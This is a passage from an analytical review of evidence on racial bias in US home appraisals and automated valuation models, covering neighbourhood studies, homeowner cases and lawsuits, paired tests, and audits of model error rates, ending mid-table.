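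Prejudice against individuals should be easier to find when people refinance, because, as Fannie Mae points out, the appraiser typically deals directly with the owner. The best-known complaints by individual homeowners also concern refinancing. Refinancing involves no contract price, so researchers often compare the appraisal with an AVM's estimate instead. Fannie Mae's study found that Black owners received slightly lower appraisals relative to the AVM, but that undervaluations of 10% or more were about equally common for Black and white owners. AEI analysed more than 240,000 refinance loans and concluded that racial bias was "uncommon and not systemic". Peter cites an early draft by Ambrose and colleagues in support, but according to Jackson's summary, their 2022 version found significantly and systematically lower appraisals for Black and Hispanic owners relative to AVM estimates. Comparisons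 with an AVM can also miss bias, because if the software undervalues Black owners' homes, an appraiser who undervalues them just as much will look accurate.

### Narrower gaps after 2020

The gap in low appraisals has narrowed since 2020. FHFA compared the years up to mid-2021, when the government set up a task force on appraisal bias (since dissolved), with April 2022 through the end of 2023, after the task force had published its plan. The gap between Black and white tracts fell from 6.0 to 3.8 percentage points, and the gap between Latino and white tracts fell from 8.3 to 5.1. The gaps narrowed partly because low appraisals became less common in Black and Latino tracts, and partly because they became more common in white ones.

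FHFA does not claim that the plan caused the improvement. House prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, so comparable sales from several months earlier may have lagged behind buyers' offers. Brookings puts the national share of low appraisals at nearly 16% in mid-2022, compared with a typical share below 10%. In Baltimore, low appraisals became more common in both groups of neighbourhoods between 2018 and 2022, and the gap narrowed because they increased more in white ones. The share rose from 1.9% to 7.3% in the typical white tract and from 10.7% to 13.3% in the typical non-white tract.

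FHFA's comparison ends in 2023, so it cannot show whether the gap stayed narrower once the market cooled. Goldstein and Kim note that an October 2024 release of the underlying data added FHA loans up to the second quarter of that year, though only for counties and larger areas. The government's catalogue describes FHFA's *Uniform Appraisal Dataset Aggregate Statistics* as a quarterly series, but in August 2025 it still listed the last change as February.

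### The price gap and the appraiser's share of it

The price gap is much larger than the gap in appraisals. In 2018 researchers at Brookings found that the median home in a majority-Black tract was worth 55% less than the median home in a white one. Homes in Black tracts tend to be older and smaller, and local schools tend to have lower test scores. After the researchers adjusted for 23 such differences, a gap of 23%, or about $48,000 per home, remained. The 2022 study estimated this remaining gap at 21% using sale prices per square foot and 23% using owners' estimates, comparing a tract that is half Black with one that has no Black residents.

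Most of this discount does not come from appraisers. The buyer and seller normally agree on a price before the appraisal, and even in majority-Black neighbourhoods 87% of appraisals match or exceed that price. Brookings also found that commercial property in Black neighbourhoods sells at a discount, although the people who value it are not the ones who appraise homes.

Appraisers can still lower prices, because a low appraisal often forces the seller to accept less. Brookings estimated that this reduces prices per square foot in majority-Black neighbourhoods by 3.3%, roughly a sixth of the 21% gap. Depending on the method, appraisal accounted for between 9% and 19% of the gap. For a home that would be worth $300,000 without the gap, a 22% discount is $66,000, of which appraisal would account for about $6,000 to $12,500. The true share could be higher if sellers who expect a low appraisal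 ask for less from the start, and would be lower if many low appraisals were correct.

Brookings also estimated that the median appraisal in majority-Black tracts was 15% lower than sale prices would predict. A typical appraisal is unlikely to fall that far below the home's contract price, because in AEI's data 83% of appraisals in Black tracts were within 5% of it, compared with 90% in white tracts. Brookings had to combine appraisals from one source with sale prices from another, so its two medians may describe different sets of homes.

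Some studies use appraisals to measure the price gap itself. *Appraised* (Howell and Korver-Glenn, 2022) compared similar homes in neighbourhoods of similar socioeconomic status and found that appraisers valued those in white neighbourhoods $371,000 higher than those in communities of color. *2022 Appraised Update* (Howell, 2023) reported that the gap grew by another $20,000 in 2022. This is consistent with the fall in FHFA's figures, because an appraiser can agree with every contract price while those prices move apart. A gap in dollars also grows when all prices rise by the same percentage. If a $400,000 home and a $300,000 home both gain 20%, the difference between them grows from $100,000 to $120,000.

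### Race or class

AEI mainly objects that Brookings mistook the effects of class for those of race in its study. Black neighbourhoods are poorer on average, and AEI argues that the study's 23 controls did not fully account for this. It reran the analysis with Brookings' data, adding controls for the neighbourhood's average credit score and the share of borrowers who buy alone.

| Controls | Gap in list price per square foot | Gap in census home values |
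|---|---|---|
| Brookings' 23 | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| Plus credit scores | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Plus credit scores and lone borrowers | 1.9% | 7.6% |

The gap in list prices disappeared with more finely mapped credit scores. AEI then also found large price gaps among 465 tracts where at least 97.5% of residents were white. After the same 23 controls, list prices per square foot were 34% lower in tracts where the typical income was 75% of the metropolitan median than in tracts where it was 200%. Peter said in American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data* that this "really suggests that it cannot be race".

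That goes too far, because the white tracts show only that class can produce a gap of this size without race. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, a reply to AEI, points out that this doesn't rule out an effect of race in other places. It also objects to both added controls, because the credit score comes from a private company's undisclosed formula and buying alone is partly a stand-in for race (70% of approved Black applicants have no co-applicant, compared with 50% of white ones). When Brookings tried other measures of income, education and wealth, its estimates ranged from 15% to 29%. But it did not have the credit scores, so it never tested the control that made the most difference.

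Few buyers know their future neighbours' credit scores, so if those scores predict house prices, they must be a proxy for something else. AEI suggests things that are hard to measure, such as deferred maintenance, noise and views. In Jacksonville, Florida, for example, 80% of the tracts with almost no Black residents are at or near the water, while the majority-Black tracts are largely in the inner city. Brookings' controls include nothing about water, and a waterfront home would cost more whoever lived next door. But neighbourhood credit scores are also closely correlated with the Black share of residents (−0.67), so some of what they capture could be buyers' reluctance to live in Black areas. Brookings cites an experiment in which white buyers were roughly 60% less likely to choose a hypothetical home in a Black or Latino neighbourhood than in a white one, even with the same crime and schools.

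AEI also asks why Black buyers don't take advantage of the supposed discount. Only 13% of Black borrowers earning more than 120% of the local median bought in majority-Black tracts in 2019. This is a fair challenge to the idea that the homes differ only in the race of the neighbours, but it isn't decisive, because a cheap home is less of a bargain if the next buyer will also expect a discount.

The two sides disagree less about history than their headlines suggest. Peter accepts that the lower incomes and wealth of Black Americans reflect "a legacy of past racism and lingering racial bias". Adjusting for income and credit therefore removes some of the effects of discrimination as well as those of class. The adjusted estimate shows how much race matters among equally well-off neighbourhoods, which is a narrower question than how much discrimination has cost Black homeowners.

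Better data on the condition and surroundings of individual homes would help show how much of the price gap fairly reflects the property. But even if AEI is entirely right, the prices that models learn from still vary with the status of nearby residents. An audit that compared only Black and white neighbourhoods would miss a model that undervalued well-kept homes in poor white neighbourhoods. Removing race from a model's inputs would not help much if they included average credit scores, which account for the whole gap in list prices in AEI's analysis.

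## Tests that change who appears to live in a home

Comparisons between neighbourhoods are open to dispute because the homes and streets differ as well as the residents. Some Black homeowners have tested for bias more directly by hiding the signs of who lived in their home and ordering another appraisal. Fair housing groups and psychologists have since run more controlled versions of this test.

### Homeowners who hid their race

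Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, a Black couple who taught at Johns Hopkins University, bought a house in Baltimore for $450,000 in 2017. They improved it and applied to refinance in 2021. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge dismisses high-profile case involving allegations of racial discrimination in appraisals* (2025), appraiser Shane Lanham valued it at $472,000, and the couple did not get their loan. In January 2022, seven months after that appraisal, they removed all evidence that a Black family lived there and had a white colleague meet a different appraiser, who valued the house at $750,000.

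Tenisha Tate-Austin and Paul Austin had a similar experience in Marin City, a historically Black community near San Francisco. They had added a deck with views of the bay and about 1,000 square feet to their house. In January 2020, Janette Miller appraised it at $995,000. For a new appraisal three weeks later, they took down their family photographs and African-themed art, and a white friend posed as the owner (Los Angeles Times, *A Black couple settles lawsuit over a home valuation*, 2023). The new appraiser valued the house at $1,482,500.

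But NPR's *Black couple settles lawsuit claiming their home appraisal was lowballed* (2023) reports that the house had appraised at $1,450,000 less than a year before Miller's visit. The couple apparently hadn't hidden anything for that earlier appraisal, yet it was within about 2% of the one their white friend obtained. Miller's appraisal was the outlier, which is consistent with bias on her part, but the earlier one suggests that the photographs did not stop every appraiser from reaching a high figure.

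Terry Horton, a Black landlord in Cincinnati, got a higher second appraisal for an apartment building he rented mostly to Black tenants. As far as the reporting shows, he did so without hiding anything. In WVXU's *Man files federal complaint alleging racial discrimination in Cincinnati property appraisal* (2023), Horton says the first appraiser left out some of the rent and hundreds of square feet, and listed two five-bedroom units as having three bedrooms. The appraiser also passed over a building across the street that had sold for almost $500,000.

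| Owners | First figure | Second figure | Increase | What the owners changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connolly and Mott, Baltimore | $472,000 | $750,000 | 59% | Photographs removed, white stand-in |
| Tate-Austin and Austin, Marin City | $995,000 | $1,482,500 | 49% | Photographs and art removed, white stand-in |
| Abena and Alex Horton, Jacksonville | $330,000 | not given | over 40% | Pictures of Black relatives removed |
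| Terry Horton, Cincinnati | $359,000 | about $450,000 | 25% | Nothing reported |

The Jacksonville figures come from The Hill's *Florida couple says home was appraised 40 percent higher*.

Unlike these four homes, Erica and Aaron Parker's home in Loveland, Ohio, had a contract price to check the appraisals against. They had agreed to sell it for a little over $500,000 when an appraiser valued it more than $42,000 below that price, according to Atlanta Black Star. They removed the signs of their race, and the next appraisal was $92,000 higher, as WCPO's *This Black family's home appraisal grew by $92,000* reports. That was about $50,000 above the agreed price, slightly further from it than the first appraisal, but only the low appraisal threatened the sale.

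An Oakland case provides the best check on the appraiser. A Black and Latino family complained that an appraisal was $254,000 below one from eight months earlier. It was also $300,000 below what the home later sold for, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Says Appraisal Co. Discriminated Against Family*. Both comparisons suggest the appraisal was far too low, but they can't show why.

### What the legal cases decided

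Few of these disputes have led to a ruling. By some estimates, there were fewer than a dozen appraisal bias lawsuits in five years (National Mortgage News, *Appraisal bias suit that sparked policy changes is dismissed*). In the Oakland case, the California Civil Rights Department announced settlements that require the appraiser and Clear Capital, the company that arranged the appraisal, to take steps against future discrimination (*Civil Rights Department Announces Settlements Over Alleged Appraisal Discrimination*, 2025).

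The Marin City couple sued in December 2021. AMC Links, which had hired Miller, reached a confidential settlement, according to North Bay Business Journal's *Firm named in Marin County real estate appraisal bias lawsuit gets settlement*. Miller settled in early 2023 for an undisclosed sum, without having to admit liability. She also agreed to attend training on the history of segregation in the county and to watch a documentary about low appraisals that features the couple.

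Their lawyer's main evidence was Miller's choice of comparables. Only two or three homes a year come up for sale in Marin City, but Miller had not looked in Sausalito and Mill Valley, which are mostly white and much more expensive. The lawyer argued that the homes there were more like the renovated house. If so, any bias probably affected the valuation when Miller chose where to look for comparables, before she made any adjustments.

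In the Baltimore case, the lender, loanDepot, settled in March 2024. It agreed to tell customers more clearly that they can challenge a valuation, and to set standards for offering a free second appraisal, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Lanham refused to settle, and in July 2025 Judge Stephanie Gallagher ruled in his favour without a trial. She also dismissed his defamation claim against the couple.

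The couple's expert was Junia Howell, and Lanham's was AEI's Tobias Peter. The two had already taken opposite sides in the research on appraisal bias. Howell analysed 1,996 appraisals by Lanham and his firm. She found that they valued homes in white neighbourhoods more highly than comparable homes elsewhere, and by a wider margin than other appraisers did. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, in *Nathan Connolly & Shani Mott v. Shane Lanham*, allowed this statistical evidence but did not let her testify on whether the appraisal met professional standards, because she is not an appraiser. She had estimated that the appraisal would have been over $600,000 if Lanham had followed those standards and his own usual practice.

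The judge later accepted that Lanham's valuations followed a racial pattern. But according to *Appraiser Vindicated*, an article by Peck, who heads a company that insures appraisers, she held that the pattern did not show he was doing more than reporting the market. She also accepted that an appraisal within the reasonable range could be discriminatory, but found no evidence that this one was.

The couple therefore failed to prove discrimination, but the ruling leaves open whether race affected the figure. The settlements are weak evidence too. One Chicago appraiser told National Mortgage News that most appraisers settle because they run out of money, since their insurance usually covers only $100,000. Lanham put his own legal costs at more than $200,000.

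Other cases remain unresolved. *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the lender Rocket said in August 2026 that they were willing to settle a suit over a Black homeowner's appraisal. Terry Horton complained to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which said in 2023 that it was investigating. His case was on the radio again in November 2026, in WVXU's *Will new federal law help reduce appraisal discrimination?* (2026).

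### Why a second appraisal is often higher

Owners usually order a second appraisal because the first one seems low, so the second figure is likely to be higher even if appraisers ignore race.

Suppose a home is worth $500,000, and half of appraisers would value it at $450,000 and the other half at $550,000. Owners who get $550,000 stop there. Those who get $450,000 take down their photographs and get a second appraisal. Half of them get $450,000 again, and the other half get $550,000. On average their figure rises by $50,000, or 11%, even though removing the photographs made no difference. The owners who contact newspapers will mostly be those whose figure rose by $100,000.

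In a fair test, researchers decide on both appraisals before anyone knows the first result, and they include cases where the second valuation is the same as or lower than the first.

### Paired tests of appraisers

The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair lending, ran seven such tests in the Baltimore area, described in *Faulty Foundations* (Lilien, 2022). NCRC recruited four couples, each with one Black and one white partner. For each test, it picked two appraisal companies at random and booked them for the same day, as close together as possible. Only the Black partner was home for one visit, and only the white partner for the other. Before each visit, the couple removed photographs and cultural items that pointed to the absent partner's race.

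One appraiser met the Black partner but never delivered a report, which left six pairs of valuations. The white partner's valuation was $6,833 higher on average. Lilien gives separate figures for two of the six tests, and subtracting them from the totals gives the result for the other four.

| Test | Black partner present | White partner present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test One | $310,000 | $350,000 | +$40,000 |
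| Test Seven | $507,000 | $553,000 | +$46,000 |
| Other four combined | $1,560,000 | $1,515,000 | −$45,000 |
| All six | $2,377,000 | $2,418,000 | +$41,000 |

In the other four tests combined, the Black partners received higher valuations. American Banker's *Property comparisons are at heart of appraisal bias, advocacy groups claim* also notes that the Black spouse sometimes got the higher valuation.

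Six pairs are too few to tell an average difference of $6,833 from chance. Even if the other four differences were all equal, at −$11,250 each, the standard deviation of the six would be about $28,000. The uncertainty in their average, called the standard error, is then:

$28,000 ÷ √6 ≈ $11,500

That is larger than the average. The results are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about $23,000 in the Black partners' favour to $36,000 in the white partners' favour, and the range would be wider if the four differences were unequal. NCRC would have needed at least 130 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $6,833.

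One appraiser's results are more suggestive of bias. In Test One he met the Black partner and valued the home $40,000 lower than the other appraiser did. NCRC then hired him for Test Seven, in the same neighbourhood, where he met a white owner and valued the home $46,000 higher than the other appraiser did. An appraiser who was simply cautious would probably have given the lower value both times. Chance could still explain the reversal, since the other appraiser was different each time.

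Service also differed in Test Three, where the appraiser took nearly 11 weeks to send the Black partner a report and did not return a phone call. When NCRC hired him again, he sent a white owner's report in 17 days. The other five Black testers received much the same service as their white partners. Appraisers who met white partners used 29 comparables in total, and those who met Black partners used 25, though the number of comparables does not by itself raise or lower a value.

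### How far apart two appraisers can be

NCRC's tests also give a rough measure of how much two appraisers disagree about the same home. Purchase appraisals are less useful for this, because appraisers usually know the contract price and stay close to it. Ignoring which partner got the higher figure, the average difference was at least:

($40,000 + $46,000 + $45,000) ÷ 6 ≈ $21,800

This is about 5.5% of the average valuation of roughly $400,000. It is a minimum, because differences in opposite directions among the other four tests would have cancelled out. It also includes any effect of race, and it comes from a few homes in one area.

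That area includes the Connolly and Mott house, whose two appraisals were $278,000 apart. The second was 59% above the first, while the largest difference Lilien highlights is 12.9%. Part of the increase may reflect rising prices over the seven months between the appraisals. But even if a 10% rise in local prices had brought the first figure to about $519,000, the second would still be 44% higher. Ordinary disagreement of the size NCRC found is much too small to explain that gap.

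The average effect of changing the apparent owner doesn't explain the $278,000 gap either, since even the top of the range from NCRC's tests, $36,000, is only about an eighth of it. A large part of the gap may instead come from the choice of comparables. The house stands on a busy road in Homeland, a mostly white neighbourhood. Lanham gave priority to homes in the northern part of Homeland, although homes elsewhere in the neighbourhood had sold for more. The only appraisal experts in the case testified that this was proper. Lanham told National Mortgage News that he had always thought $750,000 was too high.

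Race could still have influenced that choice. The couple alleged that Lanham undervalued the house partly because it adjoins the only area of the neighbourhood with a significant Black population. Taking down photographs tests only whether the appraiser responds to who appears to own the house. It is a poor test of the couple's claim, because the house stays next to the same area.

Matched-input tests are much easier to run on software, because a human appraiser would remember the first visit.

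### The same house with a different family

Researchers can also show ordinary people the same house. Bonam, Bergsieker and Eberhardt, in *Polluting Black Space* (2016), first asked 198 US adults what most Americans would associate with areas where Black people live. Poverty appeared in 53% of their lists, crime in 45% and run-down surroundings in 37%. The psychologists then tested whether such stereotypes affect how people judge a house.

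In one experiment, 30 people from the San Francisco Bay Area viewed a profile of a middle-class suburban house for sale, which included a photograph of the family living there. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see a Black or a white family. People rated the house more negatively when the family was Black, according to UIC Today's *Studies examine racial bias in pollution*. The article reports no effect in dollars, and the size of the effect on ratings is very uncertain because so few people took part.

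Another experiment did find an effect on price. The researchers told half of the participants that the house was in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and the other half that it was in a mostly white one. Those told it was mostly Black valued the house $20,000 lower, a difference of nearly 15% according to Slate. They were also less willing to buy it or live there.

Random assignment makes these results better evidence of cause than a homeowner's second appraisal. Bonam and colleagues suggest that participants used stereotypes to fill in the rest of the neighbourhood. They imagined worse services and amenities, felt less connected to the place, and so thought less of the house. Appraisers can look up local sales and drive down the street, so they have less to imagine. Consistent with this, Grodzicki and colleagues found that the racial gap in low appraisals largely disappeared among appraisers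 who had worked in the area before. A chatbot given a few photographs and no comparable sales is closer to the position of the participants than to that of an appraiser.

In a study published in 2009, the sociologist Maria Krysan and colleagues tested whether people avoid Black neighbourhoods only because they expect them to be poor. They showed adults in the Chicago and Detroit areas videos of neighbourhoods of different social classes, with actors as the residents. They varied whether the residents were white, Black or mixed but kept the streets the same. White viewers found all-white neighbourhoods the most desirable, even after the researchers accounted for social class. Black viewers preferred mixed neighbourhoods, and race had a smaller effect on their ratings. The experiment measured how much people wanted to live in a place, which may affect prices but is not a valuation.

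Furniture seems to affect how much buyers like a home more than the price they put on it. Lane, Seiler and Seiler gave home buyers virtual tours of one house with different wall colours and furnishings. Attractive staging improved buyers' opinion of the house but did not significantly change what they thought it was worth. However, the buyers weren't spending their own money, and staging might still raise a real sale price by attracting more bidders.

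## Error rates of automated models by neighbourhood

Researchers can check a valuation model against thousands of completed sales at once, whereas they have to test appraisers one visit at a time. The main independent checks found larger errors relative to price in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. Veros, a company that sells such a model, tested its own and reported no racial bias. Much of the disagreement is due to differences in which errors were counted and how.

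### How an error audit works

The auditor compares the model's pre-sale estimate for each sold home with the sale price, then uses census data to group the homes, for example into those in majority-Black and majority-white tracts. For each group, the auditor can average the percentage errors without regard to direction to measure how large they are. Averaging them with low estimates counted as negative shows whether the model tends to value the group's homes too high or too low.

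Dividing a valuation error by the home's price makes a large difference, because a $20,000 error is 20% of the price of a $100,000 home but 5% of the price of a $400,000 home. If both estimates are $20,000 too low and the lender offers 80% of the estimate, each buyer has to find another $16,000. That adds 80% to the $20,000 deposit planned by the buyer of the cheaper home, and 20% to the other buyer's planned deposit of $80,000.

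Suppose a model values four homes in each of two areas. In the cheap area every home sold for $100,000, and the estimates were $80,000, $90,000, $110,000 and $120,000. In the expensive area every home sold for $400,000, and the estimates were $360,000, $380,000, $380,000 and $400,000.

| Measure | Cheap area | Expensive area |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of error, in dollars | $15,000 | $20,000 |
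| Average size of error, as a share of price | 15% | 5% |
| Average direction of error | 0% | 5% too low |
| Homes undervalued by more than 15% | 1 in 4 | none |

The model does worse in the expensive area by dollar error or direction of error, and worse in the cheap area by percentage error or number of serious undervaluations. All four figures are correct, so an auditor who reports only one can make the model look unfair to either area.

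Averages also give a lot of weight to a few odd sales. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high. If a run-down house sells for $50,000 and the model valued it at $150,000, the error is 200%, and in a sample of 20 homes that one sale adds 10 percentage points to the average. The median would barely change, which makes it steadier, but it can also hide a group of owners whose estimates are badly wrong.

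Brown and Engler argue that tests should use only estimates made before a home goes on the market, because the asking price predicts the sale price so well that a model given it will look more accurate than it is. They also want vendors to publish errors by area and by price band, along with how many homes the model overvalues and undervalues and by how much. Vendors typically advertise a single average or median error across all areas and price bands.

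### The Urban Institute's audits

The Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, has published the best-known series of these audits. In the first, from December 2020, Neal, Strochak, Zhu and Young found that automated models made larger errors relative to price in majority-Black neighbourhoods, as The MReport described. Across this study and its 2021 follow-up, which covered Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, the percentage error was about twice as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods, according to Brown and Engler. The error in these neighbourhoods also fluctuated more over time.

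The follow-up, *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021), explained where the gap came from. DS News reported that the errors in dollars were larger in majority-white neighbourhoods. The errors were larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods only as a share of sale price, because homes there sold for much less.

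The gap in error rates between Black and white neighbourhoods may reflect race, or only differences in home prices. Models miss some features that add about the same dollar value to any house. For example, a new roof that appears in no record might add $15,000 to either a cheap house or an expensive one, so missing it produces a larger percentage error on the cheap house, whoever owns it. Comparing Black and white neighbourhoods with similar prices would separate the two explanations. Even if price accounted for the entire gap, owners in Black neighbourhoods would still face larger errors relative to what their homes are worth.

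Some evidence suggests that income matters too. Brown and Engler describe a study of 4,000 homes in Pittsburgh which found that Zillow's estimates were more uncertain in low-income neighbourhoods. The study's researchers thought the estimates might still help those neighbourhoods the most, since buyers and sellers there otherwise had less information.

Later writers often mistake larger errors for lower valuations. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) cites the Urban Institute as finding that models systematically undervalue homes in Black neighbourhoods. The Urban Institute's headline result was about the size of the errors, and errors twice as large could in principle all be overvaluations. According to Brown and Engler, automated models' errors are split fairly evenly between too high and too low, whereas appraisers in Black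 neighbourhoods mostly err on the low side. On that evidence, the software is less accurate for owners in these neighbourhoods but does not consistently undervalue their homes.

An obvious possible explanation was the condition of the homes, which most models had no data on. Zhu, Neal and Young (2022), in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, returned to Atlanta and Memphis to test this. They combined census data with records from Cape Analytics, a property-data company, and from a large records provider they did not name. After they accounted for poorer condition, the error was still as much as 5 percentage points higher in majority-Black areas, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. A difference of 5 percentage points is $7,500 on a $150,000 home.

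The same three researchers, Zhu, Neal and Young, reached a similar conclusion in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, published in 2024 in Cityscape, a journal of the US housing department. They report that condition data and more sophisticated machine learning gave a more accurate picture of the size of the errors and what contributed to them, but that majority-Black neighbourhoods still had larger errors.

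Condition may still matter. Adjusting for it in an audit helps to explain a model's errors but doesn't reduce them, although giving the model the same data might. The adjustment may also miss some differences in condition, because the state of a kitchen is hard to measure from outside the house. How much condition varies within an area may matter more than its average, because the estimates of a model without condition data tend towards the local average. Brown and Engler cite evidence that condition varies more in communities of color, and note that there are fewer such communities, so a model has fewer similar sales to learn from.

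The vendor HouseCanary published a rebuttal of the Urban Institute's studies. Brown and Engler accept that the rebuttal identified some shortcomings, but in 2023 they still considered the studies the best public work on the question.

### Errors in redlined parts of Atlanta

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk, based partly on residents' race. The grades, from lowest risk to highest, were "Best", "Desirable", "Declining" and "Hazardous", which the agency coloured red. Neal, Perry and Zhu (2024), in *To Err Is Automated*, laid these maps over home sales in Atlanta from 2018. Majority-Black neighbourhoods accounted for 76.9% of the sales in "Hazardous" areas and none of those in "Best" areas.

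| Neighbourhoods in Atlanta | Size of error |
|---|---|
| All majority-white | 12.5% |
| All majority-Black | 31.1% |
| Majority-Black and historically redlined | 43.1% |

A 43% error on a $150,000 home is about $65,000, which would make the estimate nearly useless to a lender. Error rates this high may come largely from homes that sold for very little and that the model greatly overvalued.

Most of the gap is associated with lower prices and other differences between the areas. After adjusting for those, Neal, Perry and Zhu found that errors in redlined areas were still 5.7 percentage points larger, or $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296. The cause of this remaining gap is unclear. The model may well not have used a redlining map. Homes in those areas could have been renovated more unevenly over the decades, or sold less often, and either would make prices harder to predict.

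The study also reports two much larger gaps, which are differences in sale prices rather than errors by the model. Other things equal, sale prices were 49.3% lower in redlined neighbourhoods, and 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. The 64.2% gap is far above the 23% that Brookings found nationally. Atlanta may be unusual, but the study may also have failed to adjust for some things that buyers pay for.

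### The vendor that found no bias

Veros has sold automated valuations to lenders since 2001. In 2022 its economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox published *AVM Performance*, a test of the company's own model in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, and concluded that the model showed no racial bias. Bozorgi (2023), the chief executive, sent the study to US regulators who were drafting rules for these models and suggested its method as a baseline for checking discrimination. Veros therefore had a direct interest in both the result and the choice of test, but the study gives enough detail for a reader to check the conclusion.

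Agrawal and Fox compared sales from December 2021 with the model's estimates from immediately before each sale. Fifteen of the ZIP codes were majority Black, 18 majority white and seven majority Hispanic. For each ZIP code, they calculated the median error, the share of homes the model undervalued by more than 15%, and the share it overvalued by more than 15%. They then tested whether each measure varied with the make-up of the population.

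The median error was not significantly related to race. It ranged from 1.71% to 3.96%, and its only significant predictor was the share of local homes sold that year, with a higher share predicting a smaller error. Serious undervaluation was not significantly related to race either. If anything, it was slightly more common in whiter ZIP codes, mostly because of a single outlier.

Serious overvaluation was another matter.

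| Residents | Homes overvalued by more than 15%, where the group is absent | Where the group is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.7% | 7.1% (half the population) |
| White | 8% | 6% (half the population) |
| Asian | 7.4% | 5.3% (a fifth of the population) |

All three relationships are statistically significant. Agrawal and Fox call the differences small, and say there is no evidence of bias because the model does not systematically overvalue homes in white areas. They worried only about overvaluation in those areas, since it could add to white owners' wealth. But inflated estimates can also harm owners in Black neighbourhoods who borrow against them.

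In Veros's fitted lines, the share of homes overvalued by more than 15% is 2.8 percentage points higher in an entirely Black ZIP code than in one with no Black residents, while the share undervalued by more than 15% is 0.5 points lower. Together, these errors therefore affect about 2.3 points more of the homes. The increase isn't trivial, since the combined share was roughly 9% in a typical ZIP code in the study. Veros's own figures, like the Urban Institute's, suggest that estimates are less reliable in Black neighbourhoods, though the gap is much smaller and the errors tend to be overvaluations.

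Several features of the design could have made the gap look smaller:

- **Asking prices.** A median error of 2.4% is remarkably low. It is much closer to Zillow's figure for homes on the market, where Zillow has the asking price, than to its figure for other homes. Veros draws on agents' listing data, and an estimate from just before a sale would normally come after the home was listed. If the model used asking prices, the sellers' agents had already done much of the work of judging each home's condition.
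- **Missing estimates.** The Veros model combines several methods, and when they disagree strongly it may return no value. Homes that are hard to value then drop out of the audit. If more of them are in Black neighbourhoods, the remaining sample flatters the model there. Reporting the share of homes without an estimate in each area would reveal this.
- **Large areas.** A ZIP code can contain both Black and white neighbourhoods, which blurs the comparison. Chicago is so segregated that this matters less than it would elsewhere, and one of the ZIP codes was more than 95% Black.
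- **Adjusting for sales.** Agrawal and Fox tested whether race predicted the median error after accounting for the share of homes sold. If Black neighbourhoods have fewer sales and this makes the model less accurate, the adjustment removes a disadvantage that those owners really do experience.

The choice of city probably doesn't explain why the Veros and Urban Institute results conflict. Later in 2022 Veros announced a follow-up in Chicago, Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and said that it confirmed the first result. Atlanta is one of the cities where the Urban Institute found a gap. Agrawal told National Mortgage News that the results differed because the two groups had tested different models, and that may well be right. Good results from one company's model are weak evidence about the two dozen or so others that lenders can buy.

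In 2023, Veros also compared its estimates on either side of four old redlining boundaries in Los Angeles County, where an area graded "hazardous" meets one graded two steps higher. Homes on the redlined side tended to be smaller, on smaller lots, and more varied in quality and condition. Once Veros accounted for such physical differences, the estimates on the two sides were comparable.

This does not contradict the Atlanta study, because Veros compared estimates with each other, while Neal, Perry and Zhu compared them with sale prices. Two similar houses on opposite sides of a boundary might both get an estimate of $600,000. If one then sells for $600,000 and the other for $540,000, only the first estimate is accurate.

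### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Most of these results are old for this kind of software. The Atlanta study used sales from 2018 and the Chicago study used sales from 2021, and vendors have since replaced the models tested in both. The older audits are better evidence of what can go wrong, such as thin sales data and unrecorded property condition, than of how current products perform.

Recent research has applied the same approach to models that don't estimate current home prices. *Predicting the Past*, the 2025 study of historical property records, checked its model's errors against income, poverty, race and home ownership in 160 census tracts in Cincinnati. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) compared insurance quotes between ZIP codes with different racial make-ups. In both studies, as in the housing audits, an error gap between areas doesn't identify the input that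 produced it.

Suppose prices across a city are rising by 1% a month. In a district with many sales, the model can use last month's sales, so its estimates are about 1% too low. In a district with few sales, the typical comparable sale is six months old, so the estimates are about 6% too low. If the district with few sales is mostly Black, an audit will find a racial gap of 5 percentage points, even though nobody's race or belongings affected the estimates.

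Another model might have recent sales data for both districts but value a home 5% lower if there is an old car outside. If every home in the Black district had such a car and no home elsewhere did, the audit would find the same gap. Newer sales data would fix the lagging model but not this one, whose developer would need to stop the car from affecting the valuation.

Researchers try to separate such explanations by adjusting for differences between the areas, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* adjusts for two variables and warns that any remaining disparity may partly reflect approved pricing factors that an outsider cannot observe. Housing auditors have much the same problem when a vendor keeps its inputs secret, as Brown and Engler note that most vendors do.

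The absence of a gap also proves little, as the example of the renovated homes showed. Testing whether a model responds to a particular cue requires matched inputs and access to the model, whereas an error audit needs only the model's past estimates. The audit can still show which owners get unreliable values, whatever the reason.

### What happened when algorithms started buying homes

Some companies use valuation models to decide which homes to buy and what to offer, so economists can study how prices change when this software enters a market, including the prices other people pay.

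*The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) studied 6.7 million home sales in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas between 2009 and 2021. The 400 counties there put their property records online at different times. Because models need digital records to learn from, Raymond could compare counties before and after their records went online, and with counties whose records were still offline. Investors who used algorithms bought almost no homes in a county before its records went online, but within three years they were making about 2% of all purchases.

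Raymond then compared what sellers of different races received for similar homes in the same neighbourhood (about 700 households), using software to infer each seller's race from their name and location. Before the records went online, Black and Hispanic sellers received 5.8% less than white sellers, or about $12,000 on an average home. Afterwards the gap was 3.2%.

| Buyers | Gap before | Gap after |
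|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 5.8% | 3.2% |
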